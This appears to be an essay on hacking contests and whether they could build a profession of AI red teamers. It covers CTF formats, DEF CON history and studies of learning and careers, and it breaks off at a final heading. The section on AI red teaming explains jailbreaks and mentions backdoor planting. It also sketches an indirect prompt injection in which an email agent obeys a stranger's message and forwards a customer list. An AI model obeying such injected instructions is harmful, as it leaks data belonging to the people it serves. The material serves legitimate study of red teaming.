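# Building a professional community of AI red teamers: lessons from hacking contests

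## What are hacking contests, and what is AI red teaming?

A hacking contest is a competition in which people break into computer systems that the organisers have deliberately made weak. The most common kind is capture the flag, or CTF. Each system contains a short string of text, called the flag, which players retrieve to prove that they broke in. AI red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that somebody can report the failure and fix it. Hacking contests are about thirty years old and are an established part of training for security specialists. AI red teaming became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people still enter the field from many backgrounds.

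Computer security was once in a similar position, with many skilled people but no recognised profession, and contests often get some of the credit for changing that. Whether AI red teaming could develop the same way depends first on what hacking contests and AI red teaming involve.

### How a contest works

*CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes two main formats. In the jeopardy format, the organisers post separate challenges, teams solve them in any order, and each flag scores points. The challenges are usually grouped by skill. Web challenges involve attacking a site, and cryptography challenges involve breaking a badly built cipher. In reverse engineering, players work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Forensics means examining an unfamiliar file, and "pwn" is hacker slang for taking over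 a running service. Teams work independently, so a weak team can keep solving easy problems all weekend however well the others do.

In the attack-defence format, teams compete directly to take over machines running vulnerable software while repairing the machines they already hold. Teams typically earn points at fixed intervals, such as every minute, for each machine they control. The rules usually require teams to keep the software running, since otherwise the best defence would be to switch everything off. This format is much closer to real security work, but also harsher. A strong team can seize the machines early and lock everyone else out, and some teams may go through a whole event without a successful attack.

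Attack-defence contests are also harder to organise, because players launch live attacks that must stay within the game. They are therefore less common. Of 879 events on a public calendar between 2015 and December 2020, Janse van Rensburg and Baker found that more than 87 per cent used the jeopardy format. Attack-defence made up nearly a quarter of in-person events and about 5 per cent of online ones. People who describe CTFs as a mass training ground are mostly describing jeopardy, the more artificial of the two formats.

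A few contests use real targets instead of artificial ones. In Pwn2Own, competitors try to find unknown weaknesses in real software, and prizes went up to $80,000 at the time of the survey. The contest is similar to a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of weaknesses, but Pwn2Own has a time limit.

The audience has widened too. *CTF for education* (2026) dates the contests to the late 1990s, when security professionals used them to test themselves. The hacker conference DEF CON has run one since 1996. Teachers began using the contests later.

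### One beginner's challenge, from release to write-up

Suppose a university club runs a weekend jeopardy contest for 300 teams. The board opens at six on Friday evening, and one of the web challenges is called "Day-Old Bread". Its description consists of one line, "The baker has a secret order", and the address of a small website the club built for the contest.

A player registers as a customer, orders a loaf and gets a confirmation page whose address ends in "order=1042". The player spends an hour guessing at the baker's password without success, then notices the number and changes it to 1041. The page now shows a stranger's order, because the site checks that visitors have logged in but not whose order they are requesting. Order 1 is the baker's own, and its delivery note reads "bakery{check_whose_order_it_is}".

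That is the flag, and it follows a pattern the club announced in advance (a fixed word, then some text in curly brackets), so the player recognises it at once and a program can verify it. The player pastes it into the scoring page and gets the points without a judge looking at the method.

Many contests lower the value of a challenge as more teams solve it. This club starts every challenge at 500 points. By Sunday evening, 210 teams have found the baker's order, so it is worth 100 points to each of them, including the team that found it first. A cryptography challenge that only two teams solved is still worth 490. The club uses the number of solves as a measure of difficulty, so it doesn't have to guess how hard each challenge is.

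After the contest closes, the player posts a write-up, a public account of how they solved the problem. It covers the hour wasted on passwords, the clue in the address, the change of number, and the fix, which is for the server to check that an order belongs to the logged-in customer before showing it. A beginner who never got past the login page can now follow the reasoning to the end. Players seem to produce most of this teaching material themselves. Janse van Rensburg and Baker looked closely at 22 notable competitions and found that organisers had released official solutions for only 23 per cent, while participants' write-ups were often plentiful.

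### Where "red team" came from

The player in the bakery contest attacks for points, while a red team attacks on behalf of the target's owner, with permission, so that the defenders can find their weaknesses before a real enemy does.

The term "red teaming" comes from the military. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, credit it to the US armed forces, who assigned some of their own people to play the enemy in war games. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours further back, to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its opponent.

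Soldiers also use the term for something broader than playing the enemy. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026), an article from the US Army War College, argues that red teams should challenge a commander's assumptions throughout planning. The article also suggests that a formal credential doesn't guarantee a training program will last. The US Army began teaching red teaming at Fort Leavenworth in 2004 and gave graduates a formal skill code. In 2021, by the account Oren cites, it withdrew the school's funding and spent the $2.5 million on other things.

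According to Majumdar and colleagues, security specialists borrowed the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency set up red teams to test classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for similar work. Besides attacking the network, a present-day security red team may send deceptive emails to staff or talk its way into a building. The defenders often get no warning, but somebody in charge has authorised the exercise, set its limits and expects a report at the end.

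### What AI developers mean by it

AI developers adopted the term "red teaming" quickly. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test it, and that August over 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at DEF CON. In October, President Biden signed an executive order, no longer in force, that required developers of the riskiest models to share the results of "all red-team safety tests". By mid-2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all had red teams, according to *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024).

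The meaning of "AI red teaming" is still unsettled. Gillespie and colleagues call it "fuzzy", and people now use the term for at least three rather different activities.

The most familiar kind of AI red teaming is the one-off attempt to make a chatbot misbehave. Developers give a model guardrails, which are measures meant to stop it from producing harmful output or taking harmful action. An input that makes the model act against its guardrails is called a jailbreak. Looking for jailbreaks requires no programming or access to the model's internals, so a company can recruit almost anyone to do it. In an early project that Gillespie and colleagues describe, Anthropic recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to make the AI "behave badly". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cautioned after the DEF CON event that this sort of prompting is more like stress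 testing than the work of a security red team. It also leaves out every AI system that does not run on text.

A structured test of a whole product is a bigger undertaking, because the product includes the model, the data it can reach, the other software around it and the people who rely on it. Testing all of this matters most for AI agents, which use tools to take actions over many steps. For example, an agent that sorts a shopkeeper's email might receive a stranger's message telling it to forward the customer list to an outside address, and obey. The shopkeeper did nothing wrong and may never see the message. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads while doing a task. It worked partly because the model treated a stranger's text as an order, and partly because someone had let the agent send customer data without asking. A tester who only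 chatted with the model would probably miss this weakness.

Majumdar and colleagues want product tests to cover even more. They divide red teaming into work on the model and work on the system, and spread the system work over seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the earliest stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. Some companies already do some of this. CSET notes that Google's red team also tries to steal models and to plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger word sets off.

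In expert tests for dangerous capabilities, biologists and security specialists examine how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company. They sometimes remove the model's guardrails to learn what it can do, not only what it will agree to do. They would care about a chatbot that could plan a serious attack, however polite it was, but not about one that merely swears at customers. Biden's order addressed this kind of risk in its language about national security and public health.

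Practitioners also disagree about what AI red teaming is. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test other companies' systems described it as simulating attacks to find technical risks. Other interviewees stressed finding harmful content before the public does, and one likened the job to content moderation. An agreed vocabulary may eventually come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a planned specification on red teaming whose scope starts with definitions, but the project only began in April 2025.

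### Vulnerabilities and flaws

"AI red teaming" has several meanings, and testers likewise find several kinds of problems. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit to break a system's security. The bakery site had a vulnerability that let anyone with an account read other people's orders.

A vulnerability in an AI system is one kind of flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve malice or have hurt anyone yet. Gillespie and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for an incorrect claim that its customer-service chatbot made. The chatbot was flawed even though nobody had broken in or tried to trick it.

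Under this definition, the policy can be explicit or implicit. Including implicit policies makes a tester's job harder. The bakery's failure is obvious to any programmer, but a tester who objects to a chatbot's medical advice may have to argue that the advice broke an unwritten rule.

### From player to professional

Contests alone do not make a profession. To do this for a living, the bakery player first needs a way in, such as an open contest that requires no diploma (entry). The player then solves many more challenges and reads other people's write-ups (practice). A good result gives employers something to judge the player by (selection), and a security firm offers the player a job testing real sites for paying clients (employment). One day the player finds the same mistake as the bakery's on a real shop's website. The custom in security is to tell the site's owner first and agree on when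 to publish, which is called coordinated disclosure (shared norms). The player would also like assurance that the owner will not sue. A promise or rule that gives this assurance is called a safe harbour (legal protection).

An AI red teamer needs all six. The central question is how much of the security version carries over.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of security red teaming that should draw on the older field's tools, methods and people. Gillespie and colleagues think it more closely resembles social media moderation, where workers made hard judgements about what was harmful, often on poor employment terms and with psychological harm to themselves. If they are right, a route designed to produce hackers could supply the wrong people. Majumdar and colleagues take a middle position. They want AI testers to learn from decades of security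 practice, but they object to treating red teaming as a hunt for "gotcha" flags.

The flag worked in the bakery challenge because a program could tell conclusively that the player had succeeded. An organiser could similarly plant a secret in the shopkeeper's mailbox and give points to anyone who gets the agent to send it out. Air Canada's chatbot held no flag, so somebody had to know the airline's actual policy to see that its answer was a failure. As a first guess, the security model carries over best where a tester attacks a product and success is easy to verify, and worst where the finding rests on a judgement about harm.

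## How did hacking become a profession, and what part did contests play?

Hackers in the United States won acceptance as professionals during the 1990s, while hacking contests were still small and badly organised. Contests became important later, when companies were already hiring hackers. The contests gave newcomers a legal place to practise and a way to get noticed.

### How hackers became employable

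In 1990, US agents raided suspected hackers across the country in Operation Sundevil. The press had linked the word "hacker" with crime since the early 1980s, and many hackers were breaking the law. Coleman and Goerzen write in *Anti-security* that many of today's security professionals learned by illegally breaking into phone and computer systems, though usually without meaning harm. They belonged to exclusive crews whose members competed to find weaknesses and traded secrets. Beginners who wanted to learn from the best had to get into a crew.

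*Wearing Many Hats* (Goerzen and Coleman, 2022) is the fullest history of how hacking became a profession, drawing on archives and dozens of interviews. It credits the hackers themselves, who published security weaknesses openly and remade their public image.

In November 1993, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where people could post the full details of a security weakness at once. People who reported a weakness to CERT, a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had to wait while its staff turned the report into a vague advisory. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of their history, call Bugtraq a "trading zone". People wrote in from NASA, universities and hackers' own domains, and they judged each other's findings on technical merit. A hacker with a good finding could earn the trust of people with respectable jobs, and the neutral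 title "security researcher" came to cover both groups. Chasin began moderating the list in 1995 to cut down the noise, and moderation later also kept out material such as credit card numbers. People already disagreed about whether publication helped attackers more than defenders, and AI testers now face the same disagreement.

Microsoft was a convenient target for hackers campaigning to change their image. In March 1997 a programmer named Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the list of scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was marketing as a secure system. Microsoft replied that this was "not a security flaw". That summer a Microsoft director interrupted a hacker's talk at Black Hat, a new security conference, to dispute a point about encryption. Microsoft employees then met three of their critics for dinner in Las Vegas. One critic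 called the dinner a good first effort. Another, Peiter "Mudge" Zatko of the Boston group L0pht, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes. Within weeks the L0pht was promoting a new version of its own password cracker. Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, later released a program that let attackers easily take over Windows machines.

These releases were partly for show. The Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle*, a summary of a talk about the history, describes how a select group of hackers courted journalists and popularised the term "grey hat". A white hat works within the law, a black hat ignores it, and a grey hat falls in between. These labels gave reporters and employers a way to distinguish types of hacker, when previously they had only the word "hacker".

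The effort worked for at least some hackers. In 1998 members of the L0pht testified before the US Senate, where Mudge said that hackers could take down the internet in 30 minutes. On The BlueHat Podcast (2024), one of the group remembered the hearing as a moment when "hackers were trusted". Mudge later took a senior research post at a US government contractor, according to iTnews' *Why we need hackers*. The security company @stake absorbed the L0pht around 2000. By 2002 Bill Gates was calling security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company hired hackers, including Window Snyder, who had worked at @stake. A L0pht member described the new policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Meanwhile, some hackers had started using their real names because they wanted credit for their work in an industry that might employ them.

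The hackers' two efforts do not seem to have been enough on their own to turn a fringe subculture into a workforce, although the summary of *Wearing Many Hats* says they "proved sufficient". In the paper's longer account, the dotcom boom and the Y2K scare (the fear that computers would fail when their clocks reached the year 2000) brought money into security, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government wanted far more of it. Goerzen and Coleman argue more cautiously there that, without the earlier campaign, it is not clear that anyone would have treated hackers as credible experts when the money came. This is plausible but hard to test, and some of the witnesses had taken part in the campaign they were describing. A reader who was "present for much of this" endorsed the history on the Shostack + Friends Blog and corrected only its account of early activism against surveillance.

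Hacking contests are missing from both of the causes that Goerzen and Coleman name.

### The hackers who objected

Many hackers did not want to become respectable. *Hacker Practice* (Coleman and Golub, 2008) quotes a hacker called Acid Phreak, who told *Harper's* in 1990, "There is no one hacker ethic. Everyone has his own." Hacking crews traded secret weaknesses, and posting one on Bugtraq made it worthless. Around the turn of the century, some hackers began to campaign against publishing weaknesses under the name "anti-security", or antisec. They accused those who published them of handing tools to amateurs and frightening the public, all for the benefit of companies that sold protection.

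The critics had an obvious interest in keeping their secrets, but they had a point that a salary could threaten a hacker's independence, as @stake soon showed. The company had formed largely to make money from the L0pht's talent. In 2003 it fired its chief technology officer, Dan Geer, after he co-wrote a report on the security risks of Microsoft's dominance, as Miller reported in *Strong reactions to CCIA security report give it added credibility*. Five years earlier, the L0pht had made its name by attacking Microsoft in public. People who test AI systems for the companies that make them could face the same pressure.

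### Thirty years of the DEF CON contest

Jeff Moss, who calls himself The Dark Tangent, founded DEF CON in Las Vegas in 1993. The conference had a wide-open network in its third year, and the chaos there led to the first official capture the flag (CTF) contest in 1996, which one person oversaw.

The early contests were disorganised. According to the CTF Wiki, they had no clear rules between 1996 and 2001. Teams had to bring their own machines to defend, and volunteers kept score by hand, with delays and errors that angered the players. It is also unclear who won the first contest. A blog post, *The first defcons* (2006), reports that the founder of nCircle, a security company, thought he had won it. Moss remembered a different winner, A.J. Reznor, who had memorised the whole attack and typed it on a keyboard with no monitor.

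Since 2002, a series of volunteer groups has run the contest, usually for four or five years each. The dates below are from DEF CON's own list.

| Years | Organisers | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2001 | Individual volunteers | Teams brought their own machines |
| 2002–2004 | Ghetto Hackers | The attack-defence format took its present shape |
| 2005–2008 | Kenshoto | Qualifying rounds, and more stress on attacking and repairing compiled programs |
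| 2009–2012 | DDTEK | A sponsor withdrew its hardware in 2010 and nearly sank the contest |
| 2013–2017 | Legitimate Business Syndicate | Zero-sum scoring, and publication of the game's code |
| 2018–2021 | Order of the Overflow | A public archive of playable challenges |
| 2022–2025 | Nautilus Institute | A live-streamed mini-tournament inside the final |
| 2026– | Benevolent Bureau of Birds | Partial refunds for teams that trace their stolen flags |

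The scoring rules made players defend as well as attack. *The DEFCON CTF VM* (Fuzyll, 2016) gives the usual formula as uptime multiplied by the value of the captured flags. Uptime is the share of the time that a team's services work, which automated users check at random intervals. A team with 1,000 points' worth of flags and 60 per cent uptime scores 600, so it loses to a team with 700 points' worth of flags and 95 per cent uptime, which scores 665. Legitimate Business Syndicate later replaced this formula with a zero-sum rule to stop one team from getting too far ahead. Under that rule, all teams start with equal shares of a fixed pool of points, and a team that gets hacked in a round loses some of its points to the teams that hacked it.

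As the contest improved, it became harder to enter. In *DEF CON - New CTF Organizers chosen!*, which announced Kenshoto's first year, The Dark Tangent (2005) admitted that "the average Joe hacker" could no longer easily have some fun and test their skills. DEF CON added a separate amateur contest that year, in a format closer to the early games. Within a decade, the main event was no longer an entry point for beginners.

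Running the DEF CON contest was unpaid work. In *DEFCON 17 CTF Call for new Organizers!*, Jeff Moss, writing as The Dark Tangent, invited bids to run the 2009 contest from an "evil large multinational corporation", among others, and warned the winning bidders to expect "countless thousands of hours" of work. He promised to judge bids on whether the team could manage the job, how much fun the players would have and what was new, and to publicly humiliate any winning group that failed to deliver. The outgoing organisers, Kenshoto, offered to teach their successors. When Legitimate Business Syndicate stepped down in 2017, it published a series of guides for the next group, starting with *Team Building and Proposing* (2017).

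Universities often paid these volunteers' costs. The Order of the Overflow refused corporate sponsors, partly because of what had happened to DDTEK, but many of its members were professors with university money for security education. The current organisers are more than 30 students and alumni of Carnegie Mellon and the University of British Columbia (UBC). They won a four-year term through competitive bidding, and UBC (2026) says that its science faculty and computer science department are helping with the costs.

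### What the organisers thought they were doing

The best statement of the purpose of DEF CON's CTF is *The Order of the Overflow*, a bid to run the contest from 2018. In it, Shoshitaishvili, Crowell and Doupé wrote that the contest should give the best hackers a place to show their skill and inspire the thousands who wander through the room to watch. They hoped some of those spectators would come back a decade later and beat them.

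They also had a theory of how people learn to hack. In their view, beginners twenty years earlier ran other people's attack tools and had no clear route to becoming experts. Contests now filled that gap. A schoolchild could start with picoCTF, a bright student could move on to a university contest called CSAW, and the best could try for DEF CON. The bid mentions jobs mainly in passing, as something the top players already have, at "secretive corporations and shadowy government organizations".

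The three were candidates for the role they were praising, so their praise is weak evidence that the ladder worked. But they were frank about its defects. They noted that real attackers chain several weaknesses to get from the edge of a system to its core, while the usual contest program could be broken in one step. They planned to fix this gradually over four years because players hated sudden change. In 2016 the contest had switched to an unfamiliar operating system so that automated competitors could take part, and players' resentment discouraged other contests from adopting even its good features.

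By the end of the Order's term, its university was making larger claims for the contest. ASU News' *Cybersecurity competition challenges next generation of security experts* credits it with helping thousands of people develop an "adversarial mindset". The supporting figures, 3,229 teams and 176 challenges over four years, measure attendance and effort, and nobody seems to have tested the players' mindsets.

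### How the contests spread

"Where DEF CON CTF leads, CTF follows," Shoshitaishvili and colleagues wrote. They credited DEF CON with the jeopardy board, the qualifying round, and both zero-sum and variable scoring. The description of *The Last CTF Talk You'll Ever Need* (2017), a panel of former organisers including Hawaii John and Eagle, also says that other contests around the world had adopted most of DEF CON's innovations. People who ran the contest are not ideal sources on its influence, but a blogger who helped to run a contest at ShmooCon, a hacker conference in Washington, has confirmed a small part of their claim. In *NOT CHECKMARK* (2022), the blogger recalls taking apart the code that Kenshoto and DDTEK used for their challenges and rebuilding it for ShmooCon.

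DEF CON also tied other contests to its own. By 2014 the winners of seven outside events earned places in its final, so players could follow a calendar of contests that led to a world final. A team from the German hackerspace Stratum 0 came second in one of these events, the Boston Key Party, and went to Las Vegas because the winners had already qualified, according to the team's own account, *DEF CON 22 Capture The Flag* (2014).

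Most other organisers, however, copied the jeopardy format of the DEF CON qualifier. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Capture The Flag?* (2016) gives simple logistics as the main reason for the format's popularity, and free software made a jeopardy board even easier to run. Schneider, Neef and Koch recall in *To Play or Not to Play* (2026) that attack-defence was the dominant format twenty years ago and that jeopardy has since overtaken it.

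Their paper is about ENOFLAG, a team at the Technical University of Berlin that was formed for a contest and continued after it. In 2006 a security conference in Berlin wanted local teams for its CTF, and the city had none. Lecturers gathered interested students from two courses and held meetings to prepare. The group still meets every Tuesday. It has played in more than 200 contests and organised more than 20, sometimes fielding over 40 people, many of them beginners or students of other subjects. Its members also help to teach the university's security classes, where staff can pick out future teaching assistants.

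Nineteen teams entered that first Berlin contest. The largest attack-defence contest of the time, the iCTF at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had at most 25 in 2006. Contests now normally draw several hundred teams. The number of contests grew as well. *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017) counted 100 events on the main public calendar, and *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) mentions more than 170 planned for 2020.

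Organisers ran contests for different reasons. Carnegie Mellon created picoCTF to introduce schoolchildren to computer security. The US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook ran contests to find recruits. The European Cyber Security Challenge, supported by the EU's cybersecurity agency, brings together national teams of young people. CTFtime, the site that keeps the contest calendar, also ranks teams across the whole season and weights each event so that a good result in a major contest counts for more.

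Wider participation has not made it easier to reach the top. By Carnegie Mellon University's count, a Carnegie Mellon team helped win nine of the thirteen DEF CON titles up to 2025. Blue Water, an alliance of six teams, won in August 2026. Georgia Tech says the winners included eight of its doctoral students and one of its postdoctoral researchers. The final seems to serve people already well established in security more than newcomers trying to enter the field.

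### What players learned about how to behave

A professional tester must stay within the client's limits. Contests taught something similar, mostly by building the limits into the game. The 2009 call for organisers required a separate network, no interference with the "live internet", and explicit agreement from everyone in the game. Players on a separate network had little chance to attack an outsider, so they could obey the rule without thinking much about it. The uptime formula likewise penalised teams that broke their own services while repairing them.

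Players were less consistent about respecting the contest's own equipment. Most contests now forbid attacks on the scoring system, and organisers can disqualify a team for trying. But in the talk *A Brief History of CTF*, a veteran player fondly describes a "long and storied tradition of infrastructure breaking". In 2011 one team caused havoc after escaping its confines through a flaw in FreeBSD, the operating system the game ran on. Players told these stories with admiration, but a client whose tester did the same would probably consult a lawyer.

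Publishing solutions did more for beginners. After the 2008 DEF CON qualifier, a team called the Underminers posted its solutions for "anyone interested in practicing or learning more". In *DefCon CTF 2008 Qualifications* (2008), the team thanked members of rival teams for corrections and credited three walk-throughs to the outsiders who wrote them. DEF CON has kept links to write-ups from many years of the contest, and in 2018 it urged readers to "read them, learn from them, and share them". Stratum 0 found in late August 2014, about three weeks after that year's final, that other teams had already explained almost every challenge.

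Players published write-ups of their solutions voluntarily, for the credit and because they had learned from other people's write-ups. Schneider and colleagues think this habit is fading. Players posted 11 write-ups on CTFtime for ENOFLAG's own contest in 2019, and five in total over the next six years. Some now share solutions on private chat servers instead. These counts cover one contest on one site, but a popular public collection of write-ups also stopped adding new years after 2018. The 2021 European survey found participants' write-ups plentiful, which may no longer be true.

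Organisers became more open. Several members of one organising group, the Order of the Overflow, belonged to Shellphish, a team that planned to keep competing, so they promised not to give it information or help. The group also made transparency a principle in its *OOO Philosophy*. In 2019 it released all the data from its final and invited anyone to recalculate the scores. After the 2020 final it published an account of its mistakes to help other organisers.

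Players earned their reputations under handles, as hackers always had. Professionals in the 1990s were giving up their handles, but contest players found that they could keep theirs and use their real names too. The Order's public list of members gives most people's handles beside their real names and university posts, though a few real names are blacked out. An employer can look up such a team's results on CTFtime, but it is harder to find out which of the team's forty members solved a particular problem.

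### What contests caused, and what they did not

Employers wanted hackers because software was insecure, customers had noticed, and governments were frightened. The hackers' own campaign on Bugtraq and in the press probably helped them get the jobs. Contests developed too late to be what made hacking respectable. The L0pht testified in the Senate in 1998, when the DEF CON contest still had no proper rules, and Microsoft was hiring hackers several years before the Berlin contest drew its 19 teams.

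Contests also contributed little to the profession's most important rule, which covers what to do after finding a weakness in somebody else's product. Organisers plant the weaknesses in a CTF, so players have no owner to warn and no publication date to agree on. Security researchers worked out their practices on mailing lists and in arguments with companies such as Microsoft.

The law also mattered, mostly by discouraging the old way of learning. People who learned by breaking into real systems risked a raid or prosecution, while a contest offered the same kind of problem with the owner's consent. That probably affected who took up hacking, since a cautious student or a university could now take part openly. But no one has separated this effect from those of two other changes in the 2000s: students had cheap computers of their own to attack, and universities were starting to teach security.

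The case for contests is stronger where they produced something specific. ENOFLAG exists because a conference needed teams. *A Brief History of CTF* reports that Binary Ninja, now a commercial program for taking software apart, began as one CTF team's private tool. The growth in numbers is harder to interpret because the influence ran both ways. The profession needed recruits, so employers paid for contests, and cloud computing made large contests cheaper to run. Showing that contests made players better at the job, or got them jobs they would otherwise have missed, would take a different kind of evidence.

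Unlike hacking, AI red teaming doesn't need a decade of publicity stunts to persuade companies to pay for it, because the big AI companies had red teams within two years of ChatGPT's release. An AI contest could therefore focus from the start on giving outsiders a legal way to practise. Its organisers would still have to teach disclosure separately, because contestants don't learn it by finding planted flags.

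## Do hacking contests build skill and lead to jobs?

People who play in many hacking contests almost certainly get better at contest problems. It is much less clear whether this helps them get jobs or do them better. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of people who chose to play and then chose to respond, and many of them were probably heading for a security career anyway.

### Why a contest might teach well

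The player who found the baker's order knew within seconds that the flag was right, while a student may wait weeks for a mark on written homework. The player could also attack the bakery site legally. Teammates could help during the contest, and anyone who got stuck could read a write-up afterwards.

Getting the difficulty right takes more effort. picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon's contest for schoolchildren, lost many of its 2017 players after the first few easy problems. Owens, Fulton and colleagues describe in *pico-Boo!* how the organisers went from 71 problems to 108 the next year and arranged many of them in "ramps" that slowly got harder. One ramp taught the buffer overflow, an attack that feeds a program more text than it has room for, so that the excess spills into neighbouring memory. In the first problem, players only had to type too much text to make the program crash and print the flag.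 In the second, the excess text had to overwrite the stored address of the code to run next, so that the program ran a function it would never normally run. The third also required the right inputs for that function, and the fourth added a defence that checked the memory for tampering.

Practicing on varied problems may matter more than learning any single technique. In doctoral research that included interviews with hackers and software testers, Votipka found that experts and non-experts searched for bugs in much the same way, but the experts could draw on a wider range of security experience. A jeopardy board is an easy way to get some of that range. In interviews for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), penetration testers, whom clients pay to break into their systems, partly credited contests for their intuition. They also credited earlier tests, familiar clients and years of writing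 software, and one thought the best testers they knew had been behaving like hackers since kindergarten.

Contests have obvious gaps as teaching tools, though. In *HackEd*, Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek examined 31 popular online hacking exercises, worked through 313 challenges and heard from the organisers of 15 exercises. Most of the exercises helped players pick problems that suited their experience, but 18 did not clearly group problems by concept, and few gave feedback on what a player had tried. Someone who submits a wrong flag usually learns only that it is wrong. The sample covered only exercises that named education as a goal, so purely competitive events may well do worse.

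### What students learned

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (Vykopal, Švábenský and Chang, 2020) studied an introductory security course in Singapore that used two jeopardy games as homework. Students had nearly a month for each game. Thirty-seven of the 120 students agreed to take part, and only two of the 25 who filled in the opening survey had played a capture the flag game before.

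Students who did well in the games, including the optional bonus challenges, tended to do well in the rest of the course. The correlation was 0.50 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Without the bonus challenges it fell to 0.31, partly because at least half of the students got full marks on each game. These correlations are not enough to tell whether the games taught students anything, because good students may have done well at both and the study had no comparison group doing ordinary homework.

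The games also showed that submitting a flag is weak evidence that the student found it themselves. Several pairs of students submitted the same flag suspiciously close together in time, and in two cases a student submitted the flag for a challenge they had not yet unlocked.

picoCTF offers much larger numbers. Its 2018 contest had 27,221 participants, and Owens and colleagues found that players got significantly further through the problems than in 2017. This is good evidence that fewer players gave up. It is weaker evidence of learning, because adding easy problems would raise the share that players solved even if their skills stayed the same. Students whose teachers used a new classroom feature also solved more problems, but, as Owens and colleagues acknowledge, those teachers may have been keener, or may have given marks for taking part.

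The best argument for contests may be that they get people to practice voluntarily for many hours. Chapman, Burket and Brumley report that students in the first picoCTF played for an average of 12 hours. Such practice probably improves the skills it exercises, but the evidence that those skills carry over to paid testing is mostly testimony from people who became testers.

### Would the players have become professionals anyway?

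The most studied players are those of CSAW, a yearly contest at New York University. *Profiling cybersecurity competition participants* (Bashir, Wee and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 588 of them. Of these, 61 per cent said the contest had made them more inclined towards a security career, according to De Zan's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Mitigating the cyber security skills shortage* (2021). *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition* (Wee, Bashir and Memon, 2016) surveyed another 195 CSAW players and found that 45 per cent already worked in security. For 2019, picoCTF itself reported that 64 per cent of its players had become more interested in a security career (CSRwire, *picoCTF*).

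A contest could produce figures like these without affecting anyone's career. Suppose a university has 1,000 computing students, 100 of whom already want to work in security. Eighty of them enter a contest, along with 20 of the other 900 students. If nobody changes their plans and only the 100 who already wanted security jobs get them, 80 per cent of the players will work in security, compared with about 2 per cent of the other students.

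Surveys add a second round of self-selection, because people choose whether to answer. Wee and colleagues offered a $10 gift card but admitted that players who had a bad time would probably not reply. Those who do reply have to remember what they wanted before the contest, which is hard to do accurately once they work in the field.

There are signs that selection is at work. The CSAW players rated learning about careers as their weakest reason for taking part, well below solving problems and sharpening their skills. According to De Zan's review of earlier research, Tobey and colleagues studied the National Cyber League, an American student contest, and concluded that contests might be better at engaging people already committed to security than at attracting new ones. In Britain, an evaluation of the government's Cyber Discovery programme found that students' interest in a security career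 was high from the start and did not change significantly. However, only 115 of the 35,941 people who had signed up answered.

De Zan's own study comes closest to solving the problem, because it includes people who wanted to take part and could not. CyberChallenge.IT, Italy's national programme, gives students three months of training followed by local and national contests. Each participating university admits the 20 applicants who score highest on a logic and programming test. De Zan surveyed applicants before and after the 2020 programme and conducted 50 interviews.

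Afterwards, 78 per cent of the admitted students who replied said the programme had increased their interest in security, but 67 per cent of the unsuccessful applicants said the same, so the first figure is not clear evidence that the programme succeeded. Most of the unsuccessful applicants had done little more than sit the admission test, although some had used free online lessons that the organisers added during the pandemic. In interviews, unsuccessful applicants also mentioned a new master's degree and news of data breaches.

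De Zan had planned a "difference-in-differences" analysis, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that got the training. The interviews allow a rough illustration. The 13 admitted students whom De Zan interviewed after the programme reported that their interest had risen by an average of 1.38 points out of 10, and the 16 others reported a rise of 0.98 points. The difference is only 0.40 points, so most of the apparent effect would disappear. The groups are far too small to support a conclusion, and De Zan had deliberately recruited some interviewees whose interest had changed a lot. The surveys could not support a conclusion either, because only 78 of the 560 admitted students answered both.

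The Italian data offer weak evidence of an effect on what people studied next. Among the roughly 40 respondents who had started a master's degree, 55 per cent of the admitted students had chosen security or a closely related subject, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. But the admission test selects stronger students, who would also find it easier to get into a selective degree. The data provide almost no evidence about jobs, since only 16 respondents had started work or begun looking.

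A lottery would be the cleanest way to separate the effect of a contest from selection. A programme with more good applicants than places would draw names, then follow those admitted and those turned away for perhaps five years, recording their jobs and giving both groups the same practical test. Organisers who dislike lotteries could compare applicants just above and just below the admission line, since in a programme with 20 places, the student ranked 20th is probably much like the one ranked 21st.

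De Zan considered this second design and rejected it because the cutoff score differs between universities and applicants never learn their scores. A researcher could probably solve the first problem by comparing applicants near the cutoff within each university and then pooling the results. Solving the second would require the organisers to share their records. It is possible to follow people for years. De Zan describes a study of robotics contests by Melchior and colleagues that tracked 822 participants and 451 other students over five years and found larger gains in interest among the participants.

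### What employers do with the results

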